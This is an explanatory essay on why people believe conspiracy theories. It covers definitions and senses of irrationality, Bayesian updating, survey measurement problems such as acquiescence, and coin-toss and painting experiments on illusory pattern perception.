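# Why people believe conspiracy theories: cognitive biases and the limits of rational-agent models

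## What is a conspiracy belief, and what would make it irrational?

A conspiracy theory explains an event or a state of affairs as the result of a group's secret, usually malevolent, plan. Well-known examples are the theories that the Apollo moon landings were a hoax, that the British secret service assassinated Diana, Princess of Wales, and that the US government had a hand in the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the 1990s, psychologists began to study why people believe such theories, and most of their work dates from the last twenty years. Many of them look for the answer in errors of reasoning, such as seeing patterns in chance events, or in needs that a theory might satisfy, such as a wish for certainty. Others, especially philosophers, reply that people do conspire, and that many believers reason much as anyone would who trusted the same people and had heard the same stories. The disagreement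 is partly about the facts, but it also arises because writers use "conspiracy theory" and "irrational" in different senses.

*What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023) defines a conspiracy as a secret, coordinated effort by two or more people to bring something about. Friends planning a surprise birthday party fit this definition, so the paper reserves "conspiracy theory" for the belief that such an effort has taken place, that it is of public interest, and that the public does not know about it.

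Nera and Schöpfer (2023), in *What is so special about conspiracy theories?*, distinguish a conspiracy theory from a person's belief in it. The theory is a hypothesis, and one can examine its structure and evidence without asking who holds it. A conspiracy belief is a person's acceptance of that hypothesis as true, or at least probable. Someone who believes in a real plot because of his horoscope has an irrational belief in a true theory, while a careful person may have had good reason to accept a theory that turns out false. Belief in a particular theory also differs from conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect plots, which psychologists measure without naming any theory.

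### Does the definition settle whether the theory is true?

Few academic definitions of a conspiracy theory require it to rest on weak evidence or bad reasoning. *How conspiracy theories are defined* (Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo, 2026) examined 107 definitions from academic publications and found this requirement in only ten (9%). Intention appeared in 84% of the definitions, a group of actors in 75%, secrecy in 72% and malevolence in 36%.

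Whether Watergate counts as a conspiracy theory depends on the definition. In June 1972, burglars working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices, and the White House then hid its involvement. Under a neutral definition, the claim that this happened was a conspiracy theory in 1972 and still is, even though it is true. Wikipedia's July 2019 entry also required that other explanations be more probable, which excludes Watergate, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* points out. Under Douglas and Sutton's definition, the claim was a conspiracy theory only until the public accepted it.

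If conspiracy theories are false by definition, nobody can apply the definition when it matters, before the facts are established. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, remarks that many journalists probably took Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein's first reports on the Watergate break-in for a poorly evidenced conspiracy theory, and thought so for years. The same problem arises with other verified conspiracies, meaning those now established in the public record. In the MKUltra programme, the CIA gave drugs to people who did not know they were part of an experiment. In the Iran–Contra affair, officials under President Ronald Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Someone who asserted either of these at the time would have been right, but would have sounded much like someone making a false claim.

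Defining conspiracy theories as implausible also creates a problem for psychologists. A researcher who uses this definition might find that people who believe conspiracy theories do worse on tests of reasoning. Robson, Martire and colleagues (2026), in *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, call this sort of finding somewhat circular. One might expect poor reasoners to accept more implausible claims on any subject, so the finding doesn't show anything specific to conspiracy theories.

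Adopting a neutral definition does not by itself solve this problem. Nera and Schöpfer complain that psychologists define the term broadly but then test a narrow selection of theories about vaccines, climate science, COVID-19 and the origin of AIDS. The findings may therefore hold only for unwarranted conspiracy theories, those that the available evidence does not support. Nera and Schöpfer also think the usual neutral definitions are too broad, because they include the theory that al-Qaeda plotted the September 11 attacks. They consider definitions confined to events too narrow, because the theory that scientists hide the flatness of the earth explains no event. They would instead require that a conspiracy theory accuse someone of pervasively lying to the public for harmful and selfish ends.

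That may be closer to ordinary usage. But the neutral definition has a clear advantage for studying why people believe, because it lets researchers test whether believers in true theories differ from believers in false ones. It is also compatible with the view that conspiracy theories as a class have a bad record, though philosophers disagree about whether they do. Douglas and Sutton hold a version of this view. They call conspiracy theories "epistemically risky" because secret plots leave fewer traces than open ones and because the theories contradict what most people accept. But they choose not to make falsehood part of the definition, partly because psychologists have no special access to the evidence about what governments and companies do.

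### Four things "irrational" can mean

In an invented case, Ana believes that a chemical company hid tests showing its weedkiller is poisonous. Her brother says she is being irrational. He might have any of four complaints in mind.

He might mean that her beliefs are incoherent, either because they cannot all be true together or because her degrees of confidence break the rules of probability. Suppose Ana is 60% sure that the company hid the tests and bribed the inspector, but only 40% sure that it hid the tests. Her brother can tell that she has made a mistake without knowing anything about the company, because two claims cannot be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Incoherence is a serious charge but easy to escape, since even a complete fantasy can be consistent.

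Or he might mean that she responds poorly to evidence. Independent chemists test the weedkiller and find it harmless, but Ana does not change her mind. To justify this charge, he has to know what she had reason to think of the chemists and what evidence has reached her, since she cannot have ignored a study she has never heard of.

A different complaint is that Ana forms beliefs unreliably. Perhaps she accepts whatever a certain radio host says, and the host is usually wrong. This complaint is about her track record over many beliefs, so it can be fair even if the host happens to be right about the weedkiller. If Douglas and Sutton are right that conspiracy theories are risky as a class, then a habit of preferring whichever explanation contains a plot would also be unreliable.

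Finally, the belief may serve Ana badly. Douglas and Sutton review studies that link conspiracy beliefs with refusing vaccines and with fear of exclusion, and they suggest that the theories may worsen the frustrations that draw people to them. This objection concerns the consequences of believing, which can also count in favor of a belief. Tsapos (2025), in *Dimensions of Conspiracy*, applies rules from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Under one of these rules, "maximax", a person picks the option with the best possible outcome. If believing in a plot might help to bring down an oppressive government, then under maximax it can be rational to believe. But maximax ignores how likely the good outcome is and how bad the others are, and a more cautious rule may lead to the opposite choice. A large possible benefit also doesn't make the theory more likely to be true.

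Proving one of these charges does little to prove the others. For example, a villager's doctor, priest and family might all tell her that a foreign vaccine is a plot to sterilise girls. She has found them honest in the past and has no source that contradicts them, so she refuses the vaccine for her daughter. Her beliefs are consistent and she has weighed the testimony sensibly, but her belief about the vaccine is false and may do the child great harm.

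### Bayes' rule, and what a bias departs from

Incoherence and poor response to evidence both presuppose some account of how confidence ought to move. The standard account is Bayes' rule. In the form that uses odds, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the theory is false)

In symbols, with H for the theory and E for the evidence:

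P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The prior is the probability that a person gives the theory before seeing the evidence. A claim's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that claim is true.

Suppose Ana is 10% confident that the company hid bad results, which is odds of 1 to 9. She asks to see the tests and the company refuses. She thinks a guilty company would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one, worried about trade secrets, 30% of the time. The first is three times the second, so her odds triple to 3 to 9, and her confidence rises to 25%. Her neighbour used to work for the company and has caught it lying before, so he starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. He agrees with Ana about the two likelihoods, so his odds also triple, to 3 to 1, and his confidence rises to 75%. After the same refusal, Ana is still doubtful and her neighbour is fairly sure,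 but both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

Bayes' rule does not specify what prior probability to start from. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dentith thinks that most people set their priors for conspiracy theories too low because they underestimate how often people have conspired. How often people have conspired is a historical question that Bayes' rule cannot settle.

The rule does forbid treating every possible outcome as support for a theory. If a refusal to publish raises Ana's confidence in her theory, publication has to lower it. On her own figures, a guilty company would publish 10% of the time and an innocent one 70%, so publication would cut her confidence from 10% to about 1.6%. She might object that a guilty company would publish forgeries. But if guilty companies publish as often as innocent ones, they also refuse as often, and a refusal isn't evidence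 either way.

In a rational-agent model, a person updates beliefs by the rules of probability, or chooses what has the best expected result given their information. Psychologists use such models as one standard for identifying cognitive biases. A bias is a systematic departure from a standard, meaning that the errors lean in one direction rather than scattering at random. Calling a judgement biased therefore requires naming the standard. In the conjunction fallacy, where people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, the standard is the rules of probability. When someone sees a meaningful pattern in a run of coin tosses, the standard is how the coin actually produced the run. The neighbour's high prior departs from neither standard, so calling him biased would need further argument, for instance that he exaggerates how often the company lied.

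### Telling true from false, and being ready to say yes

Psychologists seldom know anyone's priors. They can more easily present a list of claims, some true and some false, and record which ones a person accepts. Signal detection theory, first developed for problems such as picking out a faint signal from noise, gives them a way to score the answers. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. From the two rates one can work out discrimination, which is how well the person tells true from false, and response bias, a general readiness to say "true" whatever the claim. (Response bias is a tendency, and unlike a cognitive bias it need not be an error.)

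The usual measure of discrimination, d′, compares the hit rate (the share of true claims a person accepts) with the false-alarm rate (the share of false claims they accept). Each rate is converted to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and d′ is the first position minus the second. Person A accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which gives positions of 0.84 and −0.84 and a d′ of 1.68. Person B accepts 95% and 50%, which gives positions of 1.64 and 0 and a d′ of 1.64. The two are almost equally good at telling true from false, but B accepts claims far more readily. The usual measure of this response bias, c, is the average of the two positions with its sign reversed, so a negative value means a tendency to accept claims. It is 0 for A and −0.82 for B.

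| Person | Accepts of true claims | Accepts of false claims | Discrimination (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| C | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | +0.82 |

If all three answered a questionnaire that contained only false theories, B would accept half of them and C almost none, so B would look like a much worse judge. If the questionnaire contained only true theories, C would look worst, having missed half the real plots. B and C differ almost entirely in how readily they accept a theory. Whether B's readiness is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Where missing a real plot would be a disaster, it may be reasonable to accept some false theories to avoid that.

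Robson and colleagues applied this approach. In the largest of their three studies, 663 people rated 32 claims from "completely false" to "completely true"; half the claims were verified conspiracies and half were unverified. Instead of d′, the researchers used the area under a curve of hits against false alarms, which amounts to the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen verified claim above a randomly chosen unverified one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the average was 0.61. People who believed the unverified claims more strongly also tended to believe the verified ones more strongly (r = 0.70). The researchers classed 258 participants as indiscriminate believers, 200 as good discriminators, and 205 as indiscriminate sceptics, who leaned towards "false" and told the two kinds of claim apart poorly.

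The study deliberately recruited many people who endorse fringe theories, so those proportions do not describe the general public. The score is also a limited measure of reasoning. Robson and colleagues acknowledge that some unverified claims may be true and that the ratings reflect a lifetime of exposure to evidence. A participant who has never heard of MKUltra may well rate it as false even if she reasons well.

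### Three families of explanation

Explanations of conspiracy belief fall into three broad families. One appeals to reasoning errors: believers see patterns or intentions that are not there, or combine probabilities wrongly. Another appeals to needs, which Douglas and Sutton group into wanting knowledge and certainty, wanting safety and control, and wanting to think well of oneself and one's group. They list several reasoning errors, including the conjunction fallacy, under the first of these needs, but it seems better to treat errors and needs separately because either can occur without the other.

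The remaining family of explanations looks to people's circumstances, especially whom they trust and what information reaches them. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, whom Tsapos discusses, traced belief in demonstrably false conspiracy theories to a "crippled epistemology", meaning that believers know little and much of what they know is wrong. *The sociodemographic correlates of conspiracism* offers a more sympathetic version. It suggests that when institutions have mistreated a group, its members can reasonably take that as evidence of bad intentions now.

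All three can be partly right, since they affect different stages of the same process. A person must first come across a theory, which depends on circumstance. Past lies from an institution may then raise the person's prior belief in the theory, a tendency to see patterns may make weak evidence look strong, and friends who share the belief may make it hard to give up. Different people may also reach the same theory by different routes. A correlation of 0.3, moderate by the standards of this field, accounts for only 9% of the variation between people (the square of 0.3), so even a well-established influence leaves most of the variation to be explained by other factors.

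The families of explanation can be tested against each other where their predictions differ. If circumstances alone explained conspiracy beliefs, believers should do no worse than anyone else at judging a sequence of coin tosses, where there is no institution to distrust and everyone has the same information.

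## How is conspiracy belief measured, and how much does the question decide?

Before researchers can study how believers judge coin tosses, they have to identify the believers. Nearly all do this with questionnaires, in which participants rate how far they agree with each of a set of statements and their score is the average rating. The choice of statements and answer options has a large effect on how many believers a survey finds, and a smaller effect on who the believers seem to be.

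### The main questionnaires

The oldest kind of measure asks people whether they agree with a list of well-known conspiracy theories. *Epistemic beliefs' role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation* reports an American survey from 2016 in which 45.7% of respondents agreed that an organised conspiracy, not Lee Harvey Oswald alone, killed President Kennedy. A survey brief from the Carsey School of Public Policy put agreement at around 10% for the claims that the Earth is flat, that NASA faked the moon landings and that COVID-19 vaccines contain tracking microchips. How common conspiracy belief appears to be therefore depends on which theories are on the list.

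Lists also become outdated and work less well across countries and age groups. The Kennedy assassination, for example, means less to a Swedish teenager than to an American pensioner. Some items also pick up party loyalty. An American who agrees that Barack Obama was born abroad may mainly be expressing dislike of Obama. By contrast, *Conspiracy theory question wording appendix* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) includes an item that could draw suspicion from supporters of either party. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 the claim that someone murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to cover up his crimes.

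General scales don't ask about named events. The best known is the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* (Karlsson, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) used it with Swedish adults and school students. The scale's 15 statements cover five themes: government wrongdoing, secret global rulers, hidden contact with extraterrestrials, threats to health and liberty, and control of information. One statement is that small unknown groups have more power over world politics than heads of state do, and another is that scientists fabricate or suppress evidence to deceive the public. The five answers run from "definitely not true" to "definitely true".

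The Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire is shorter and more general still. It has five statements, for instance that politicians usually hide their real motives and that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions. Respondents rate how likely each is to be true, from 0% to 100%. A well-read cynic who believes no particular conspiracy theory could score quite high, partly by design. Whether a strong conspiracy mentality leads people to believe particular theories is less clear. Even *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (2024), which defends the concept, acknowledges that each may influence the other. The template in *Conspiracy suspicions as a proxy for beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2017) is a compromise. Researchers can adapt it to almost any topic, such as vaccine safety, to ask whether people suspect a plot without tying them to one version of it.

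Researchers have also tested belief in theories they made up. In 2011 the psychologist Viren Swami and colleagues gave Austrian participants invented claims about the energy drink Red Bull, including that its maker pays food inspectors to keep quiet. Participants could not have heard this theory before, so prior exposure could not explain their agreement with it. Those who accepted existing conspiracy theories on a separate list tended to accept the invented one too.

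How damning that result is depends on what the participants meant by agreeing. Someone who has never heard the Red Bull story may mean only that it sounds like the kind of thing a drinks company would do. Nera and Sutton (2025), in *Convictions or Plausibility Judgements?*, examined how often people use agreement in this weaker sense. They asked 582 Americans about ten theories, then asked whether the available evidence settled each one. Among people who had chosen "completely agree" or "completely disagree", 76.9% thought the evidence definitely proved them right. In a later study with 495 participants, agreement correlated more strongly with judging a theory true (r = 0.92) than with judging it plausible (r = 0.82). So people who answer strongly usually hold a conviction. But the 76.9% combines firm believers with firm sceptics, and all ten theories were already in circulation. When people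 agree with an invented theory, it remains quite likely that they mean only that it is plausible.

### Acquiescence and the choice of answers

Every statement in a typical questionnaire asserts a conspiracy, so a person who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content can look like a believer. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence. It may come from politeness, haste, or having no opinion and choosing "agree" by default.

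The answer options can also distort a survey's results. *Agreeing to disagree* (Sutton and Douglas, 2020) criticised a survey in which 45% of participants seemed to agree that COVID-19 was a Chinese bioweapon designed to destroy the West. Four of the five answer options were degrees of agreement, and the fifth was "do not agree". The researchers who ran the survey replied in *Do letters about conspiracy belief studies greatly exaggerate?* (Freeman, Waite and colleagues, 2020) that they had chosen the scale to catch any degree of endorsement, because they wanted to know whether even slight belief went with breaking social distancing rules.

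Garry, Ford and Johns (2020), in *Coronavirus conspiracy beliefs, mistrust, and compliance*, tested the objection on 2,057 adults in England. Some received the original options, some the reverse (four ways to disagree and one to agree), and the rest a balanced set with a "don't know" option. Under the original options, 23% agreed that Muslims were spreading the virus as an attack on Western values, compared with 13% under the balanced set. Across six such statements, agreement under the balanced set was 62.3% of the level under the original options, and under the reversed options it was only about a quarter of that level. The critics were therefore right that the original options exaggerated how many people believed these things, but the correlations between belief and following the rules, which were Freeman and colleagues' main concern, hardly changed.

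A more direct way to measure acquiescence is to negate the statement. The political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts did this for 53 questions in surveys in the United States and China, randomly giving each respondent either the original statement ("Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump") or its negation. If people answered only from belief, the share accepting the original would equal the share rejecting the negation. The original wording produced more apparent belief for all but one question. The exception was about whether the US government planned the September 11 attacks, where the original wording produced 12.5 percentage points less. Among the rumours and conspiracy theories, the largest gap was 43 points, for a question about Obama's birthplace put to Chinese respondents, few of whom can have had a settled view on it.

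Hill and Roberts then used the two versions to correct the estimate. They assume that acquiescence raises apparent belief under one wording by as much as it lowers it under the other:

original wording = true level of belief + acquiescence

negated wording = true level of belief − acquiescence

If acquiescence raises measured belief under the original wording as much as it lowers it under the negated wording, the average of the two results is the true level, and half the gap is the acquiescence. One question concerned a real event, the FBI director's October 2016 letter to Congress about newly found Hillary Clinton emails. With the original wording, 64% appeared to believe that he had sent it, and with the negated wording 22% did. The corrected figure is 43%, with 21 points of acquiescence. The assumption that the two effects are equal is convenient, but nobody has tested it.

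Researchers can also replace agree-disagree questions with the explicit-choice format, which Scott Clifford, Yongkwang Kim and Brian Sullivan proposed in 2019. Respondents choose between a conspiratorial and a conventional explanation of the same event. In *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?*, Clifford and Sullivan (2023) cite the earlier finding that fewer people endorsed the conspiracy when they had this choice. Some of that drop probably reflects less acquiescence. But the format also changes the question, because someone who gives a plot a 40% chance of being real will pick the conventional explanation if it seems more likely, even if they might "somewhat agree" that there was a plot.

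Their own experiment suggests that the usual agree/disagree format can create a little belief as well as exaggerate it. Over about a week in 2021, they questioned American volunteers up to four times, varying which theories each person saw before the final round. Rating a theory once in this format made people about 3 percentage points more likely to endorse it a week later. Seeing it in all three earlier rounds had much the same effect. They found no such rise with the explicit-choice format. An earlier exploratory study of theirs had found no effect from either format, so the 3-point figure is tentative.

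### Careless, insincere and weakly held answers

Some respondents barely read the questions. Suppose nobody in a sample believes the Earth is flat, but one person in ten clicks "agree" or "disagree" at random. Half of those will click "agree", and the survey will put flat-earthers at 5% of the public. The rarer a belief is, the larger the share of its apparent believers who answered at random.

Careless answers can also make the wrong people look like believers. After Hill and Roberts corrected a coding error that affected 14 respondents, their data implied that acquiescence was strongest among people with postgraduate degrees, the opposite of what decades of survey research had found. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* traces this to bad data. It reports an August 2025 repeat of the experiment with 2,193 people on the original survey platform and 3,036 on a more carefully run panel.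 The pattern reappeared on the original platform but not on the second, where average acquiescence was about 5 points instead of 10 to 15. People who invent a postgraduate degree to qualify for paid surveys apparently also click "true" without much thought. A weaker version of the pattern remained even among people on the original platform who passed every attention check.

Surveys also miss some believers who keep quiet because they expect ridicule. An experiment with 8,290 people in seven countries let respondents reveal their views indirectly, and found that they systematically under-reported conspiracy beliefs when asked outright. Because errors run in both directions, no single correction can turn a headline percentage into the true one.

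People's answers to questions about conspiracy theories mostly stay the same from one survey to the next. In a panel that answered the same questions repeatedly, differences between people accounted for about 96% of the variation in belief in specific theories, after allowing for measurement error, and changes within the same person over time for only 4%. For conspiracy mentality, differences between people accounted for 91%. This counts against the idea that most answers are made up on the spot, although a habit of agreeing with statements could be just as stable as a belief.

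### Has belief risen over time?

In American polls, 73% of people said that conspiracy theories are "out of control", and 59% thought that people are more likely to believe them now than 25 years ago. In 2022, the political scientist Joseph Uscinski and colleagues tested whether belief had risen. They compared repeated American polls on 46 theories, some going back half a century, and polls on six theories in six European countries. They also tracked Americans' general conspiracy thinking from 2012 to 2021. Some theories gained believers and others lost them, but the researchers found no systematic increase on any of these measures.

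Comparisons of this kind are more reliable than any single percentage. If a question exaggerates belief by 10 points every time pollsters use it, the change between two polls is still about right. But pollsters can only repeat questions they have asked before, so a theory that appeared in 2020 has no earlier figure for comparison. The American data also end in 2021, so they miss any later change.

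### How a rating habit can look like a bias

Explanations of conspiracy belief rest mostly on correlations, which a habit of giving high ratings can seriously distort. Suppose a researcher shows people strings of coin tosses and asks them to rate, from 1 to 7, how far each string seems to follow a pattern. The same people then rate a list of conspiracy theories from 1 to 7. Half of them, for reasons that have nothing to do with coins or conspiracies, mark everything one point higher than the other half do. Apart from this shift, the two sets of ratings are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of one point.

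The habit adds 0.25 to the variance of each set, raising it to 1.25 (0.25 is the variance of a variable that is 0 for half the sample and 1 for the other half). The covariance between the two sets is also 0.25, because the habit is all they share, so the correlation is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. A correlation of that size between seeing patterns and believing in conspiracies would be publishable in this field, even though it would come entirely from how people use rating scales.

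The same doubt applies to some evidence for a general conspiracist mindset. Karlsson and colleagues sorted 430 people into four groups by their answers to the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, and found that the groups ranked in the same order on all five themes. This pattern could reflect a general tendency to suspect plots, but it could also reflect a tendency to agree with any statement, since agreement with each of the 15 statements counts as conspiracy belief. When Garry and colleagues mixed conspiratorial statements with official ones, the answers split into two clusters by the direction of the wording, which suggests that some people had agreed with both.

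Scoring the coin task for right and wrong answers removes most of the problem of high ratings, but careless answers are still a problem. A participant who clicks at random will do badly on the coin task and endorse more far-fetched theories than an attentive sceptic, so the two scores will correlate even if they are unrelated among attentive participants. A list of only unsupported theories may also measure plain credulity, which is one reason to include verified conspiracies, as Robson and colleagues did.

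### What each kind of study can establish

A one-off survey can show that two things go together in the people surveyed, but not which came first or whether something else produced both. Garry and colleagues found that the strongest believers in coronavirus conspiracies were much less willing than the weakest to follow future guidelines. The gap was over a third of the answer scale, and it shrank to a fifth after the researchers accounted for distrust in doctors, scientists, the government and the World Health Organization. Distrust may therefore explain much of what looked like an effect of the theories. But conspiracy belief remained strongly linked to whether people would try to stop friends and family taking a vaccine.

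Experiments deal with hidden causes by assigning people to conditions at random. If people who have just recalled a time when they felt powerless endorse more conspiracy theories than a control group, the recall caused the difference. It is less clear whether it changed their beliefs or only briefly changed their answers. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people a childhood or twenty years of bad treatment by officials. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) pooled 279 studies of psychological motives and found weaker links with conspiracy belief in experiments than in correlational studies. The links also varied with the scale used to measure belief. Short manipulations may be weak substitutes for lasting conditions, or the correlations may partly reflect other causes.

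Longitudinal studies, which question the same people several times, can show whether a rise in anxiety, for example, comes before or after a rise in belief. This is better evidence of causal direction than a single survey, but a third factor that changes over the same months, such as losing a job, could still cause both rises. The stability of conspiracy beliefs also limits these studies. If only a few percent of the variation is within people over time, a study of a few months has very little change to explain, and the causes of most believers' beliefs probably came before the first questionnaire.

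## Do believers see more patterns in randomness?

Illusory pattern perception, the habit of seeing meaningful order in random events, may be one early and lasting cause of conspiracy belief. Researchers often test for it with coin tosses, which involve no institution for people to distrust.

### How chance produces order

In ten tosses of a fair coin, there is a 46% chance of getting at least four heads or four tails in a row. In a hundred tosses, the chance of a run of six or more is about 80%. Most people expect random tosses to alternate more than this, so real ones often look rigged. For *Connecting the dots*, Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) took 100 random tosses from a website. The first ten they showed to participants happened to be HTHHHHHHTH, which has six heads in a row and reads the same in both directions.

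A cluster of real events can look just as suspicious. Around the start of 2012, Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez remarked that several left-wing Latin American leaders had recently been diagnosed with cancer, including the presidents of Argentina, Paraguay and Brazil, a former president of Brazil, and Chávez himself. He said the laws of probability could hardly explain this, and asked whether it would be strange if the United States had secretly developed a way to cause cancer. In *Suspicious binds*, van der Wal, Sutton and colleagues (2018) use the story to separate the steps from a coincidence to a conspiracy theory. Chávez noticed a cluster, rejected chance as the explanation, and suggested a cause.

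Noticing the cluster was reasonable, even though the Argentine president turned out not to have cancer. Rejecting chance is harder to justify. Suppose there were 20 such leaders, each with a 10% chance of a cancer diagnosis over a few years. The chance of five or more diagnoses would be only about 4%. That isn't enough to rule out coincidence, because people would have been equally struck by other clusters, such as heart attacks among conservative leaders or plane crashes among bankers. If there are 30 unrelated clusters like these, each with a 4% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is over 70%. Even someone who rightly rejects chance still has to choose between a plot and other causes, such as habits leading to cancer that leaders of a similar age might share.

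People are often right to reject chance, however. *Randomness as Inference* gives the example of eight black cars passing in a row, which might lead someone to infer that a foreign dignitary is in town. In *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum treat a judgement of randomness as an inference about whether a random or a regular process produced what a person sees. By Bayes' rule, ten heads in a row multiply the odds that a coin is two-headed by 1,024, because a fair coin produces that run once in 1,024 attempts and a two-headed coin produces it every time. Someone who thought at first that one coin in 10,000 was two-headed should now put the chance at about 9%, while someone who started at one in ten should be 99% sure. Believers might therefore see too many patterns simply because they start with a low prior for randomness, meaning they rarely expect chance to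 be the explanation.

### Coin tosses

Van Prooijen and colleagues began with a correlational study of 264 Americans, who rated ten strings of ten coin tosses from 1 ("completely random") to 7 ("completely determined") and then rated all hundred tosses together. The average rating was 2.82. People who gave higher ratings believed more strongly in well-known conspiracy theories (r = 0.37), in an adapted version of the invented Red Bull theory (r = 0.44) and in supernatural phenomena (r = 0.38).

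These correlations are sizeable for this field. But every string was random, so wrong answers were always high ratings, and a general tendency to give high ratings could explain part of the correlations.

In their next experiment, van Prooijen and colleagues tried to change how many patterns people saw. Participants guessed the next toss after each string of coin tosses. Half were told to look for a pattern and trust their intuition, and the other half were told that the strings were random and that each toss had a 50% chance of being heads. Those told to look for a pattern rated the strings as more patterned (4.03 against 3.32 on a 7-point scale), but they believed no more strongly in conspiracy theories or the supernatural than the others.

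Van Prooijen and colleagues nevertheless reported an indirect effect. The instructions raised pattern ratings, and people with higher pattern ratings had stronger conspiracy beliefs. The researchers multiplied these two relationships together and found that the product was reliably above zero. They concede that they cannot draw conclusions about causality without a direct effect. To see why, suppose a researcher gives thick-soled shoes to a random half of the children in a school. The shoes raise the children's measured height, and taller children read better because they tend to be older. Multiplying the two relationships gives a positive indirect effect of shoes on reading, even though the shoes don't improve anyone's reading. Random assignment shows that the shoes changed height, but not why height and reading are related. In the coin experiment, it likewise doesn't show why pattern ratings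 and conspiracy beliefs are related. Poor education or careless answering might raise both.

The missing direct effect isn't good evidence against causation either. In this experiment, each extra point of pattern perception was associated with about 0.1 points more belief on a 5-point scale. If that whole relationship were causal, the instructions would have raised belief by only about 0.07 points. The researchers would have needed well over a thousand people in each group to detect such a small difference reliably, but they had 223 in total, and their main analysis covers only about 180.

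In *Replication of Study 2 by van Prooijen et al*, Salim (2025) repeated the experiment with 227 Americans for a course at Stanford University. The instructions again raised pattern ratings (4.15 against 3.16) and again had no direct effect on belief. Pattern ratings were hardly related to belief in well-known conspiracy theories (r = 0.07, compared with 0.23 in the original experiment). Their correlation with belief in the Red Bull theory was 0.16, down from 0.29. Salim suggests that seeing patterns may matter more for unfamiliar theories, on which people have no settled view. That is possible, but the difference between the two new correlations is small enough that it could be due to chance.

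Other researchers continue to rely on indirect effects. *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports two experiments, with 278 and 296 people, in which threatening information about genetically modified food or the release of nuclear sewage increased belief in plots by other groups, partly through pattern perception. The threat may well have increased belief, but an indirect effect can't establish that seeing patterns was the reason. The same caution applies to claims that losing control makes people see patterns and therefore believe in plots.

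### Paintings, and the direction of cause

If believers gave high ratings to everything, they would also give higher ratings than nonbelievers to patterns that are real. To test this, van Prooijen and colleagues showed 214 people nine paintings by either Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint, or Victor Vasarely, who painted regular geometric designs. Participants rated how clearly they saw a pattern, from 1 to 7. The average was 2.74 for Pollock and 5.82 for Vasarely.

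| Correlation with pattern ratings | Pollock | Vasarely |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known conspiracy theories | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Red Bull theory | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Supernatural beliefs | 0.32 | −0.31 |

Conspiracy belief correlated with seeing patterns in the Pollock paintings but not in the Vasarelys. This is the paper's best evidence that believers are more prone to seeing illusory patterns, rather than patterns in general. It doesn't entirely rule out the possibility that believers tend to give higher ratings, because most people rated the Vasarelys near the top of the scale, which left little room for higher ratings.

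Careless answering could explain some of these results too. A person who clicked at random would average 4 for both painters, which is too high for Pollock and too low for Vasarely, and would average 3 on the supernatural scale, where the typical score was 2.12. Enough such people would produce the supernatural row of the table. They would explain less of the link with well-known conspiracy theories, where the typical score (2.81) was already close to 3. Participants also rated how familiar each painting was, and nearly everyone said the paintings were unfamiliar. Those who claimed some familiarity believed more strongly in the well-known theories (r = 0.38), a link as strong as the one with patterns in Pollock. Van Prooijen and colleagues suggest that believers may overestimate what they know. Or some participants may just have used the upper end of every scale more freely, which could also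 explain the link with patterns in Pollock.

Believing in conspiracy theories may also lead people to see more patterns. In another experiment, van Prooijen and colleagues randomly assigned 228 people to read an article that either encouraged or dismissed suspicion about US government surveillance and the September 11 attacks. Those who read the suspicious version agreed more with statements such as "Many things that happen in the world are no coincidence" (4.73 against 4.36 on a 7-point scale). They also believed a little more in other well-known conspiracy theories, though not in the Red Bull theory. Because assignment was random, the article caused these differences. Accepting one conspiracy theory may lead people to see connections elsewhere, which would produce a correlation even if seeing patterns had never made anyone a believer.

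### Three experiments that found no link

Two years before *Connecting the dots*, Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit (2015) tested whether believers have a low prior for randomness. *Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It* reports three experiments, with 107 students, 123 students and 217 adults recruited online. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Coincidence or Conspiracy*, participants in the first experiment rated 40 strings of 12 Xs and Os from 1 ("certainly random") to 6 ("certainly not random"). The researchers told them that some strings came from a fair coin and others from a non-random source, such as a sports team's wins and losses.

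People who believed one conspiracy theory tended to believe others, but they were no more likely than sceptics to call a string of Xs and Os non-random, even when the alternative to chance was malevolent human interference. Believers also judged the strings accurately by a mathematical standard that treats a string as less random the more easily a simple procedure could generate it. For example, participants correctly rated XXXXXXXXXOOX as less random than XOOXOXOOOOXX.

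These null results would be unlikely if the correlation were near 0.4, because even the smallest of the three samples was almost certainly large enough to detect it. They are more plausible if the correlation is near 0.1, which would go undetected more than four times in five with a sample of 107 and about two times in three with a sample of 217.

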